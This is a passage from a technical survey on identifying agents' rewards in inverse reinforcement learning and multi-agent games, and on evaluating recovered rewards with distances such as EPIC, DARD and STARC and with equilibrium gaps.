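If the two agents share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the condition simplifies to requiring that only constant potentials have the same average over next states under every action. This is also the condition for recovering a state-only reward from a single agent, so a second discount factor can replace AIRL's assumption that the reward ignores actions. However, the analyst has to know both discount factors, which are harder to observe than a change to the environment, such as a moved wall.

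Cao and colleagues also show that AIRL's condition that all states are linked is necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward if outcomes are certain. The same holds for random outcomes if each state offers as many actions with independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. They also show that an analyst can test whether a state-only reward is plausible. If the reward depends only on the state, a single function V must explain every difference between actions, which means 300 equations for 100 unknowns in the example above. For a taxi driver who dislikes left turns, these equations would usually have no solution.

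Rolland and colleagues checked their condition on 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares when the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Two discount factors were also enough in the grid.

These calculations assume exact policies and transitions. When these are estimated, small errors can make a deficient matrix appear to have the required rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore look at the matrix's second smallest singular value, which measures how far it is from losing another degree of rank. If each transition matrix is accurate to within ε, this value must exceed ε √(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. For four actions and γ = 0.9, that is about 2.5ε. Cao and colleagues add that even when two environments satisfy the condition,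 they can be so similar that small errors in the policies produce large errors in the reward.

### A deadline in place of a second environment

A fixed deadline can provide the same kind of information as a second environment. If nothing of value comes after the deadline, an agent considers only its immediate reward on the last step. One step earlier, it also considers which state it will be in at the end. If its reward does not change over time, the shift in its choices as the deadline approaches reveals how much it values each state.

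Kim, Shiragur and colleagues studied this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for noisy agents whose actions have deterministic outcomes. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes and to any known reward at the end. For the reward to be recoverable, there must be a time step at which the agent could be in any state, and its possible routes must give it enough different ways to divide its time between the states.

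Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. A route of seven state visits starting from A can visit (A, B, C) a total of (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) or (4, 3, 0) times. These three sets of counts are linearly independent, so the agent's choices identify the reward up to a constant.

The method fails, however long the deadline, if the agent has to alternate between two groups of states. In that case, adding c to every reward in the first group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the second does not change the agent's choices, because the two amounts cancel on each round trip.

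### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered, no matter how many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any process with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose changes depend only on its own previous value. Suppose a sailor receives an extra reward of 5 on every windy day. The sailor cannot change the wind, so the bonus does not affect the sailor's choices in any environment. Mean-field games have the same problem because no single agent can influence the population.

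This does not necessarily make predictions wrong, as long as the agent still cannot control the variable. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when every reward that fits the observed agents leads to an optimal policy in a particular new environment. Their answer is another rank condition, which holds exactly when observing an agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

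They tested the idea on a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step. The reward was not identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information. A policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind pattern. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the wind can take.

A second test used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the matrix had rank 552, short of the required 799. The recovered rewards nevertheless predicted the firm's behaviour when volatility was at least 15 times higher. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly. The reward had no undetermined constant, because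 no combination of those three quantities is constant.

### Why a game needs more

A second environment helps less in a game. If the transitions change, the other agents also change their policies, which changes the weights in the opponent-averaged reward. The two observations then concern different averaged rewards, so the one-agent condition does not apply.

Additional equilibria provide more equations, but the full reward has many more unknowns. With two agents, four actions each and 100 states, each agent's reward has 1,600 values, one for each state and pair of actions. Every new equilibrium adds 400 equations and 100 unknown state values, for a net gain of 300. Recovering the reward up to a constant therefore requires at least six equilibria, and six may not be enough if the agents behave similarly in them. Most work on games restricts the reward instead.

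### Payoffs made of known features

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the two players have exactly opposed interests, so a single payoff table Q(a, b) describes both players' payoffs. It also assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, Q(a, b) = φ(a, b) · θ, where only the weights θ are unknown.

Suppose the first player has m actions and chooses them with probabilities μ, and the second has n actions and chooses them with probabilities ν. Taking action 1 as the reference for each player, the QRE formula gives

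Σ_b ν(b) [φ(a, b) − φ(1, b)] · θ = λ log [μ(a) / μ(1)] for every other action a of the first player, and

Σₐ μ(a) [φ(a, b) − φ(a, 1)] · θ = −λ log [ν(b) / ν(1)] for every other action b of the second.

This gives m + n − 2 linear equations in d unknowns. The weights are unique exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank d, which is possible only with at most m + n − 2 features.

A penalty kick makes a small example. The kicker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left or right. The kicker receives θ₁ if they choose different sides, plus θ₂ for shooting right, and the goalkeeper loses whatever the kicker receives. With θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 1 and a temperature of 1, the kicker shoots right 62.5% of the time and the goalkeeper dives right 62.2% of the time. An analyst who sees these frequencies and knows the temperature can write

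0.25 θ₁ = 0.50, from the goalkeeper's choices, and

−0.245 θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.51, from the kicker's.

The first equation gives θ₁ = 2, and the second then gives θ₂ = 1. The goalkeeper's choices reveal part of the kicker's payoff only because their interests are exactly opposed.

If the kicker has no preference for either side (θ₂ = 0), both players choose each side half the time whatever a goal is worth. The goalkeeper's equation becomes 0 = 0, which any value of θ₁ satisfies. The rank condition therefore depends on how the players behave as well as on the features, so an analyst can check it only after estimating their play.

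Recovering the payoffs depends heavily on the features. A game between two players with ten actions each has 100 payoffs but provides only 18 equations, so without features 82 degrees of freedom would remain. When the features are too numerous or the play too uniform, Liao and colleagues return a set of weights instead of a single estimate. This set shrinks towards the true feasible set as data accumulate, but it stays bounded only because they assume a limit on the size of the weights. When the rank condition holds, the squared error in the payoff table falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed plays.

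Liao and colleagues extend the method to zero-sum Markov games by assuming that the action values are also weighted sums of known features. Each state then gives m + n − 2 equations for the same weights. Once the analyst knows the action values, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from them gives the reward.

This removes the ambiguity from shaping only by assuming that the action values have a form that excludes it. Shaping subtracts the same number from every action value in a state. If some combination of the features could represent this shift, it would cancel from every equation and the rank condition would fail. The condition therefore holds only for features that cannot represent shaping. Observed play cannot confirm that the true action values have the assumed form, because it reveals only the differences between action values.

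### An unknown temperature

The penalty-kick calculation used a known temperature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) considers the same kind of zero-sum game when the temperature is unknown. The equations then determine only the ratio of the weights to the temperature, so they can't distinguish careful players with little at stake from careless players with a lot at stake.

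Virk and colleagues fix the scale by setting the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They prove that the weights and the temperature are then unique exactly when the rank condition holds and play is not uniformly random. In the penalty kick, a length of 1 gives weights of 0.89 and 0.45 and a temperature of 0.45. The relative importance of the features is correct, but the absolute values of the weights and temperature depend on the chosen length.

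This held in simulations where the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The direction of the weights stayed accurate, and the estimated temperature rose or fell in proportion to the assumed length.

Another test compared the method with one that assumes a temperature. The test used random games with ten actions per player and a true temperature of 2. The table gives the error in the weights after 10,000 observed plays.

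| Method | Assumed temperature | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind inverse game theory | none | 0.124 |
| Standard method | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Standard method | 1 | 0.503 |
| Standard method | 4 | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is needed when the temperature is unknown, but they gave the method the true length of the weight vector, which is equivalent to knowing the temperature. The large errors also follow from arithmetic, since halving or doubling the temperature does the same to every weight.

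For many purposes, such as predicting play against a new opponent, the analyst needs only the ratio and not the scale, as long as the player's carelessness stays the same. The scale matters when an outside amount enters the game. To predict how a kicker would respond to a cash bonus, for example, the analyst must know how the bonus compares with the other payoffs. Observing the response to a bonus of known value would fix the scale with evidence instead of a convention.

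### Payoffs that add up

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi consider a restriction that needs no features. They assume a zero-sum game in which the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the first player's action and another that depends on the second's:

R(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b).

The first player's choices then reveal the differences in f, and the second player's reveal those in g. For each state, Freihaut and Ramponi derive a linear system whose matrix has rank |A| − 1, so they conclude that the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

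That conclusion is right for one-step games. In longer games, the equations also contain the unknown values of the next states. The analyst can choose any value function and solve for a separable reward that fits it, so one number per state remains free, as with a single agent. Removing this ambiguity would require a second environment or a further assumption.

The restriction also excludes most of what makes one-step games interesting, because if the payoffs add up, each player's best action is the same whatever the other does. The penalty kick is excluded, for example, because the best side to shoot at depends on where the goalkeeper dives. Separable rewards are more plausible in games with many steps, where players can still affect each other by changing the state.

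### The same agent with different partners

An agent's partners are part of its environment, so giving it new partners can change that environment just as moving a wall can. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this idea to separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others.

In their model, each agent has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which concerns only itself, and a level of altruism αᵢ. In a group of n agents, it acts on the reward

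Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αᵢ / (n − 1) · Σₖ rₖ(s, aₖ),

where the sum runs over the other members. An agent with αᵢ = 0 is selfish, and one with αᵢ = 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own. Negative values describe agents that want the others to do badly. If every agent has αᵢ = −1, the game is zero-sum. If every agent has αᵢ = n − 1, they all share the same reward.

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. They also assume that an intrinsic reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action. This last assumption excludes the zero-average ambiguity, because a term that does not vary with the others' actions can average to zero over those actions only if it is zero.

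They do not consider the assumption restrictive, because the state can record any interaction between agents. But recording it brings the ambiguity back in another form. Suppose each joint action in some state leads to a different new state, and the agent's reward there depends on what its partner did. The analyst can change the rewards in those new states by amounts that average to zero over the partner's play. Observing a second partner rules out some of these changes, but if partners have three or more actions, two partners give only two equations for at least three unknowns.

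### One group, two groups and n + 1 agents

Villin and Dimitrakakis find that intrinsic rewards are identifiable only up to shaping with one group at a QRE, even if the altruism levels are known. As in the one-agent theorem, the potential enters through the transitions, here averaged over the partners' actions. If an agent is not selfish, uncertainty about its partners' rewards also adds an unknown amount in each state.

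When the agent joins a second group, those averages change. Rolland and colleagues' condition then applies, with the averaged transitions under the two sets of partners replacing the two environments. If the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, a selfish agent's reward is identifiable up to a constant. If an agent is not selfish, the analyst must also determine its partners' rewards, which is possible if every agent appears in two groups that meet the condition. The condition fails if both sets of partners behave the same way, or if their actions do not affect the transitions.

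One extra agent is enough to form the groups. In a two-player game, three agents can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them. In an n-player game, n + 1 agents can form three groups, with each agent in at least two of them.

The main theorem concerns n + 1 agents whose altruism is unknown. If every agent appears in two groups that meet the rank condition, the analyst can recover all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. This is possible because an error in αᵢ would change agent i's reward by an amount that depends on its partners' rewards, and no single correction to rᵢ could compensate for this in both groups.

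The theorem also requires that agents can affect one another's intrinsic rewards. In a game with a single state, the rank condition always holds because 2|S| − 1 is 1, but each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on its own action. An altruist therefore cannot affect its partner's reward and behaves exactly like a selfish agent, so its altruism cannot be detected in the data.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the QRE is unique, as Freihaut and Ramponi do, but their identification argument does not need this.

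### Tests with random games

An analyst can rarely choose the groups or verify the rank condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian methods, which update prior beliefs about rewards and altruism with demonstrations from all the available groups. Their direct method, DRP, assumes that each group plays a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Their main method, PORP, first estimates the policies and then gives more weight to rewards under which each policy is close to a noisy best response. A variant instead measures how much an agent could gain by deviating.

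The first test used random three-player games with 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, which allowed four different groups of three, and the agents' altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. Every method received 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, divided equally among the groups it observed. The table gives averages over ten runs. Random guessing would produce an altruism error of 1.

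| Method | Groups observed | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error (×10³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| PORP, deviation variant | 4 | 0.392 | 0.338 |
| DRP | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| PORP | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| PORP, deviation variant | 1 | 1.431 | 1.003 |
| DRP | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 |
| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 |

PORP's altruism error was about 15 times smaller with four groups than with one, for the same total amount of data. This is the clearest evidence that changing partners helps. The comparison with MAMQL and MA-AIRL is less even because both were given data from only one group, although Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted them to the altruism model and gave them the true amount of noise, which the Bayesian methods had to infer. When PORP also had only one group, its altruism error was still less than half of MAMQL's.

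DRP's error of 0.059 with a single group is surprising, since one group should leave the rewards ambiguous. The prior may explain it, because it favours intrinsic rewards near zero, and the true ones were 1 for some randomly chosen state-action pairs and 0 for the rest. Many shaped versions of these rewards would need larger or negative values. The demonstrations also came from an exact QRE, as DRP assumes.

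DRP was less reliable in a second set of games, with four players, 16 states and six available agents. It did worse as the number of demonstrations grew, which Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute to the difficulty of fitting a QRE to more data. Inference from one group was very hard in these games, and using five groups reduced the errors substantially. Using more than five did not always help, because each group then had fewer demonstrations.

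### A kitchen with unfriendly cooks

The second test checked whether the inferred rewards could produce behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. Three simulated cooks worked in pairs in a small version of Overcooked with 3,420 states. The first cook was rewarded for delivering soup, the second for both cooking and delivering it, and the third for cooking it. All had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so the demonstrations showed only selfish or slightly hostile behaviour.

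After inferring the intrinsic rewards from 1,000 demonstrations, the experimenters replaced one member of the first pair with an AI agent. They gave it the inferred rewards and set its altruism level between −8 and 8, while its human-like partner pursued its own true reward. They compared the result with that of an AI agent that knew the true rewards. The last column of the table shows the error in how well the partner fared, averaged over all altruism levels.

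| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Policy error | Partner's value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the old policy | n/a | n/a | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With PORP and three pairs, the partner did almost exactly as well as it did with the agent that knew the true rewards, at every level of altruism. Making a MAMQL agent more altruistic did not help its partner, and sometimes the partner did worse. The agent acted to increase the partner's estimated reward, and it relied more heavily on that estimate as its altruism increased.

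Shaping may explain part of the failure. A shaping term inferred from one pair of cooks cancels only while both behave as they did in the demonstrations. Once the AI agent acts differently, it may pursue states that have no real value to its partner.

MAMQL was again given data from only one pair in this test, and PORP also had a large error when limited to one pair. Most of the improvement therefore came from observing more pairs. The simulated cooks followed the method's own altruism model, and the method requires known transitions. It also assumes that altruism does not depend on the partner. People who are kind to friends and cold to strangers would violate this assumption, and the test does not measure how much less accurate the estimates would then be.

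### Choosing a reward by convention

If no second environment, partner or credible restriction is available, an analyst can still pick a single reward by adding a rule. Economists call this normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers a broad family of such rules for one agent with noisy choices. The analyst picks a reference distribution μ over actions and requires the average reward under it to equal a chosen number g(s) in every state:

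Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

If g is set to zero, putting all the weight on one action gives that action a reward of zero, which is a common choice for the action of doing nothing. Spreading the weight equally across actions instead makes the rewards in each state sum to zero.

Every such rule selects exactly one reward from those that differ by shaping. To find it at temperature 1, the analyst estimates the policy π with an ordinary classifier that predicts actions from states, and then uses regression to solve

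Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′)),

where a′ follows μ. The reward is Q(s, a) minus the average of Q(s, b) over actions b drawn from μ, plus g(s).

An assumption that yields a unique reward can still yield the wrong one. Suppose the analyst of the Go/Wait game assumes that (Wait, Wait) has a reward of zero in every state. In s₁ and s₂ all joint actions are equally good, so they all receive zero. This leaves a reward of 7.2 for (Go, Go) in s₀ and zero everywhere else. This shaped reward leads to the wrong action when the destinations swap. The assumption is false, because the true reward for waiting in s₁ is 10, but the analyst cannot tell this from the players' original behaviour.

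The paper proves that every reward that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. An analyst who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can therefore use log π(a | s) as the reward and skip normalisation. The choice of reward matters for predictions under new transitions or discount factors, and for interpreting the reward itself.

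A normalisation can also express real knowledge. If the reward is the patient's outcome, and hospital records show the average outcome for patients in each condition under current treatment, the analyst can set g(s) to that average. The missing evidence then comes from the records, and the equation only includes it in the calculation.

In a game, a convention must also specify how each agent's reward depends on the other agents' actions. If this choice is arbitrary, predictions can be wrong when a partner changes its policy, even if the transitions stay the same.

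## How recovered rewards are evaluated

Every method so far returns a reward, or a set of rewards, even when its assumptions are false. In simulations, experimenters can check the result because they wrote the ground-truth reward. They have developed several tests, and a reward can pass one and fail another.

### Return of the learned policy

The oldest test is to run the learned policy and add up the ground-truth reward it earns. This is simple in a cooperative game, where all agents share a return. In a competitive game, an agent's return also depends on its opponent's skill, so Yu and colleagues counted a learned agent as better if it earned more against an expert and the expert earned less.

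A high return shows that a policy imitates the expert well, but it is weak evidence that the recovered reward is accurate. In the contest *MA-UITD* uses as a test, the policy MAMQL learned for the target-seeking agent earned −7.44 against an expert adversary, close to the expert's −7.23. Yet the reward MAMQL learned for that agent was almost unrelated to the ground-truth reward.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found a similar gap for a single agent when they ran AIRL with a state-only reward in a maze. The policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward earned −5.43, about as much as a policy trained on the ground-truth reward (−5.19). When they trained a new policy from scratch on the final learned reward in the same maze, it earned −27.3. The learned reward was apparently reasonable for the moves the first policy made, but not for those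 an untrained policy makes.

Pairing a learner with an expert can also hide faults in the learner's policy. Suppose an expert at rock-paper-scissors plays each action a third of the time at random, and a learner always plays rock. The learner breaks even on average against the expert, just as another expert would, but an opponent who plays paper will beat it every time.

### Correlation with the ground-truth reward

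The Pearson correlation compares the rewards themselves. If x and y are the true and learned rewards on a sample of moves, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

ρ = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)²].

The Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and does not change if we add a constant to either reward or multiply it by a positive number. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the rankings of the rewards, so it is unaffected by any change that preserves the order of the reward values.

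Potential-based shaping can change both the Pearson and the Spearman correlation between a recovered reward and the true one. In the Go/Wait game, the true rewards for the four moves (s₀ to s₁, s₀ to s₂, s₁ to the end, s₂ to the end) are 0, 0, 10 and 2, and the shaped rewards are 9, 1.8, 0 and 0. Both sets of rewards explain the players' behaviour perfectly, yet their Pearson correlation is −0.53 and their Spearman correlation is −0.89.

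Some papers report squared error instead, but it is no better. On these moves, the shaped reward has a mean squared error of 47, while an uninformative reward of zero everywhere has an error of 26. Squared error makes more sense when the method's assumptions rule out shaping, as they do for Villin and Dimitrakakis given observations of enough groups.

An alternative is to add up the discounted rewards over each trajectory and correlate the true totals with the recovered ones. In the Go/Wait game, the true and shaped totals agree exactly, so this test cannot detect the shaping, even if the analyst has stored the reward in a form that will fail when the transitions change.

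The totals always agree up to a constant if all trajectories share a start state and an end state. With several possible start states, shaping can change the correlation by any amount. Giving one of two start states a very large potential under both rewards pushes the correlation towards 1, because the added term dominates the totals, while giving it large potentials of opposite sign under the two rewards pushes the correlation towards −1. Gleave and colleagues found a milder effect for an agent that moves along a line from random starting points, where the correlation of totals made two equivalent rewards look very different.

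Yu and colleagues first write that their correlations compare true and inferred rewards "for the same state-action pairs", but then that they compare each trajectory's true return with the classifier's signal. The second description is more specific and suggests that they correlated trajectory totals. If so, MA-AIRL's high correlations are poor evidence that its potential function absorbed the shaping, because shaping has little effect on this test. *MA-UITD* clearly correlates rewards step by step, so the two papers' numbers may not be comparable.

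### A distance that ignores shaping

Gleave and colleagues proposed a comparison that removes shaping first. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), takes four steps:

1. For each state s, compute m(s), the average reward for leaving s, over actions and next states drawn at random.
2. Use m as a potential. The canonical form of the reward is R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄, where m̄ is the average of m over all states.
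3. Do the same for the other reward.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms on a sample of moves. The distance is √[(1 − ρ) / 2].

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. It is a pseudometric rather than a true metric because it can be zero for two different functions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this distinction as essential for comparing rewards.

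The second step works because shaping also changes m. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so using the new m as a potential cancels the added Φ terms.

In the Go/Wait game, suppose we draw the four states, including the end state, equally often. Suppose also that the true reward is 10 for any move out of s₁ and 2 for any move out of s₂, including moves that cannot happen. Then m is 0, 10, 2 and 0 in the four states, with an average of 3. For the shaped reward, m is 2.7 in every state.

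| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 9 | 6.3 |
| s₀ to s₂ | 0 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| s₁ to end | 10 | 0 | −2.7 |
| s₂ to end | 2 | 0 | −2.7 |

For the first move, the true reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 − 0.9 × 3 = 6.3, and the shaped reward gives 9 + 0.9 × 2.7 − 2.7 − 0.9 × 2.7 = 6.3. The EPIC distance is zero.

EPIC also distinguishes this harmless shaping from the harmful kind. The shaped reward stored by state and joint action fails when the destinations swap. Its EPIC distance from the ground truth is 0.24, because the canonical form covers every next state, not only the one each action used to reach.

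Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, whatever the transitions are. The loss is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy makes some move more often than the sample does. The guarantee is very loose. With four states, four joint actions, uniform sampling and γ = 0.9, K can be as high as 64, so a distance of 0.01 would allow a loss of about 100 times ‖R‖₂. It does show that the loss disappears as the distance goes to zero.

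In the maze, the distances predicted returns well. Rewards learned from labels and from preferences between trajectories had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and policies trained on them did about as well as those trained on the true reward. The two versions of AIRL had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new policies trained on their rewards did badly.

However, the distance depends on which moves are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was correct everywhere except at one rarely visited "mirage" state, where it was higher than at the real goal. The distance was only 0.017 on moves by a random policy and practically zero on an expert's moves. On a mixture of both it was 0.40, because the mixture often got around the wall and then wandered. Demonstrations alone are therefore a poor sample, since a reward can be wrong in states that experts never visit.

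### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC evaluates rewards on random pairs of states, including pairs that no move connects. It includes these deliberately, because moves between them may become possible in another environment. But the demonstrations used to learn a reward contain no evidence about such moves. In the Go/Wait game, setting the reward for every impossible move to zero in both the true and shaped reward tables raises the EPIC distance between them from 0 to 0.73, even though the rewards for possible moves are unchanged.

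Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. DARD draws next states from a model of the environment. Its transformed reward is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. In the Go/Wait game, with all joint actions equally likely, this gives 5.4, −1.8, 0 and 0 for the four moves under both rewards. The distance is zero again, whatever the tables contain for impossible moves.

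Wulfe and colleagues tested this with an agent that has to cross a field of bouncing balls. A reward they fitted to a shaped version of the true reward trained good policies, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, while its DARD distance was 0.03. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences slightly better than one learned from labels, although policies trained on the first earned 33 and those trained on the second earned 82. DARD correctly rated the reward learned from labels as better.

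DARD assumes that the transition dynamics will stay much the same, and noise can dominate the comparison if all the moves available from a state earn nearly equal rewards. It can still use rewards for impossible transitions, because S″ is a successor of s′ and may be unreachable from S′.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, add another kind of equivalence. In a given environment, only the average reward for an action matters, not how the reward divides among the possible next states. For example, the Mars rover would make the same choices if it received 0 for both outcomes on the slope instead of 10 or −10, because the average would still be 0. EPIC and DARD do not remove such differences.

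A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance removes both these differences and shaping, divides each result by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. One simple way to do the first step is to fix any policy π and compute

average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)].

This is the advantage of action a under π, the same quantity that AIRL's classifier learns for the expert's policy. Here the two rewards must use the same π, which could be a policy that chooses actions at random.

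A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, relative to the range of returns in the environment. EPIC has no such bound, because a reward can be large while the agent's choices barely affect its return. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

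Estimates of the distance between rewards can be poor in large environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct value is zero. Their estimate for the negative of the true reward was 1.71, so the shaped reward still ranked correctly as closer to the true reward.

The guarantees also hold only for the transitions used in the calculation. On the rover's original slope, the STARC distance between a reward of 10 or −10 and a reward of 0 was zero. If engineers make the slope safer, the first reward favours the slope and the second does not. Similarly, the shaped Go/Wait reward stored by joint action has a STARC distance of zero from the true reward in the original game, but the largest possible distance once the destinations swap. An analyst who knows what will change can compute STARC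 with the new transitions. EPIC is more useful when the change is unknown, if the learned reward is reliable on unfamiliar moves.

### One distance for each agent

Gleave, Wulfe, Skalse and their colleagues designed their distances between reward functions for a single agent. The same formulas work for a game if A is the joint action and the analyst compares each agent's learned reward with that agent's true reward. This comparison removes the effect of shaping even when each agent has its own potential, as the shaping theorem for games allows. The sample should include all the joint actions that might occur later, not just the common ones. Each agent's distance should also be reported separately, since a low average can hide one agent whose learned reward is badly wrong.

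In a one-step game with a single state, the canonical form subtracts the average reward, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the two rewards across joint actions. In the noisy stag hunt, the first hunter's true payoffs are 3 when both hunt stag, 0 when only the partner hunts hare, 0 when only this hunter hunts hare, and 1 when both hunt hare. The first alternative that fits the same behaviour has payoffs of 3, 0, 1.3 and −10, in the same order. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.19 and their EPIC distance is 0.64, so EPIC separates them clearly. It should, because they predict very different choices when the partner always hunts hare.

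The two misleading rewards that fit the pure equilibrium also differ from the true reward. The distance is 0.35 for the one that removes an equilibrium and 0.66 for the one that adds equilibria.

The first noisy hunter hunts stag 78.4% of the time and the second 89.4%. Weighting the joint actions by these frequencies would reduce the first alternative's distance from 0.64 to 0.47, because the hunters rarely both choose hare. If the analyst instead averaged both rewards over the partner's usual play before comparing them, they would be practically identical. A test that compares opponent-averaged rewards therefore cannot detect terms that average to zero.

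Using joint actions also makes the test too strict, because it treats them as one decision-maker's choices. Suppose we add 5 to the first hunter's payoff whenever its partner hunts stag. The hunter cannot influence this bonus, so its choices stay the same with any partner, but the EPIC distance from the original reward is 0.39. In a one-step game, we could remove this difference by subtracting, for each partner action, the hunter's average payoff over its own actions. In longer games, this may discard differences that matter to the agent's choices, because an agent can often influence what its partner does later.

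The distances above also ignore scale, which can matter. Doubling the rewards of an agent with a fixed temperature makes it play less randomly but leaves every distance unchanged. Relative scale matters when adding the agents' rewards together, for example to choose an outcome that is good for the group.

The guarantees on losses do not carry over directly to equilibria, and Skalse and colleagues leave games to future work. A lemma by Freihaut and Ramponi implies a simpler bound. If each agent's learned reward is within ε of its true reward for every state and joint action, and the transitions are known, then at an equilibrium of the learned rewards no agent could gain more than 2ε / (1 − γ) by changing its policy alone. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2. Shaping does not change how much an agent could gain this way, so before applying the bound the analyst can choose potentials that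 bring each agent's learned and true rewards as close together as possible.

### Measures based on equilibrium

Another approach is to train agents on the learned rewards and check whether their joint policy is an equilibrium under the true ones. The Nash imitation gap of a joint policy π̂ is

max over agents i and policies πᵢ of [Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂)],

where π̂₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. It is zero exactly when π̂ is a Nash equilibrium. The rock player's weakness, for example, produces a gap of 1 if a win pays 1, because its opponent could switch to paper.

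Agents can have a gap of zero and still earn little. In the Go/Wait game, (Wait, Wait) has a gap of zero because neither player can reach s₁ alone, but it earns 1.8 instead of 9. If the players each choose Go 90% of the time, they earn 7.6 on average, about four times as much, but their gap is worse, at 0.65, because either would gain by always choosing Go.

The gap also penalises accurate imitation of noisy experts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at a temperature of 1, the experts cooperate about 13% of the time. Each could gain 0.25 by always defecting, and a perfect copy of their play has the same gap.

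Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore define two gaps that are zero at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Their QRE imitation gap includes the entropy bonus in every value and adds up the possible gain over all states. Computing it requires finding each agent's best policy against the others. The policy stability gap avoids this by comparing each agent's policy with its noisy response to the current joint policy:

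max over agents i of Σₛ KL( πᵢ(· | s) ‖ σᵢ(· | s) ), where σᵢ(aᵢ | s) is proportional to exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) / λ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the calculation needs only the action values of the current policies.

If both prisoners choose by tossing a coin and the temperature is 1, the Nash imitation gap is 0.75 and the other two gaps are both 0.26. In a one-step game, the QRE imitation gap always equals the policy stability gap times the temperature. In longer games they differ, because the policy stability gap is measured one choice at a time, while the QRE imitation gap measures the effect of switching to a whole new plan. The policy stability gap is not in units of reward, so its size does not show how much reward an agent is losing.

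Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that recommends actions to several agents, such as a navigation app that directs drivers. They distinguish two measures of how well a learned mediator σ replaces an expert mediator σ_E:

- The value gap is the most that any agent loses under σ compared with σ_E if everyone follows the recommendations.
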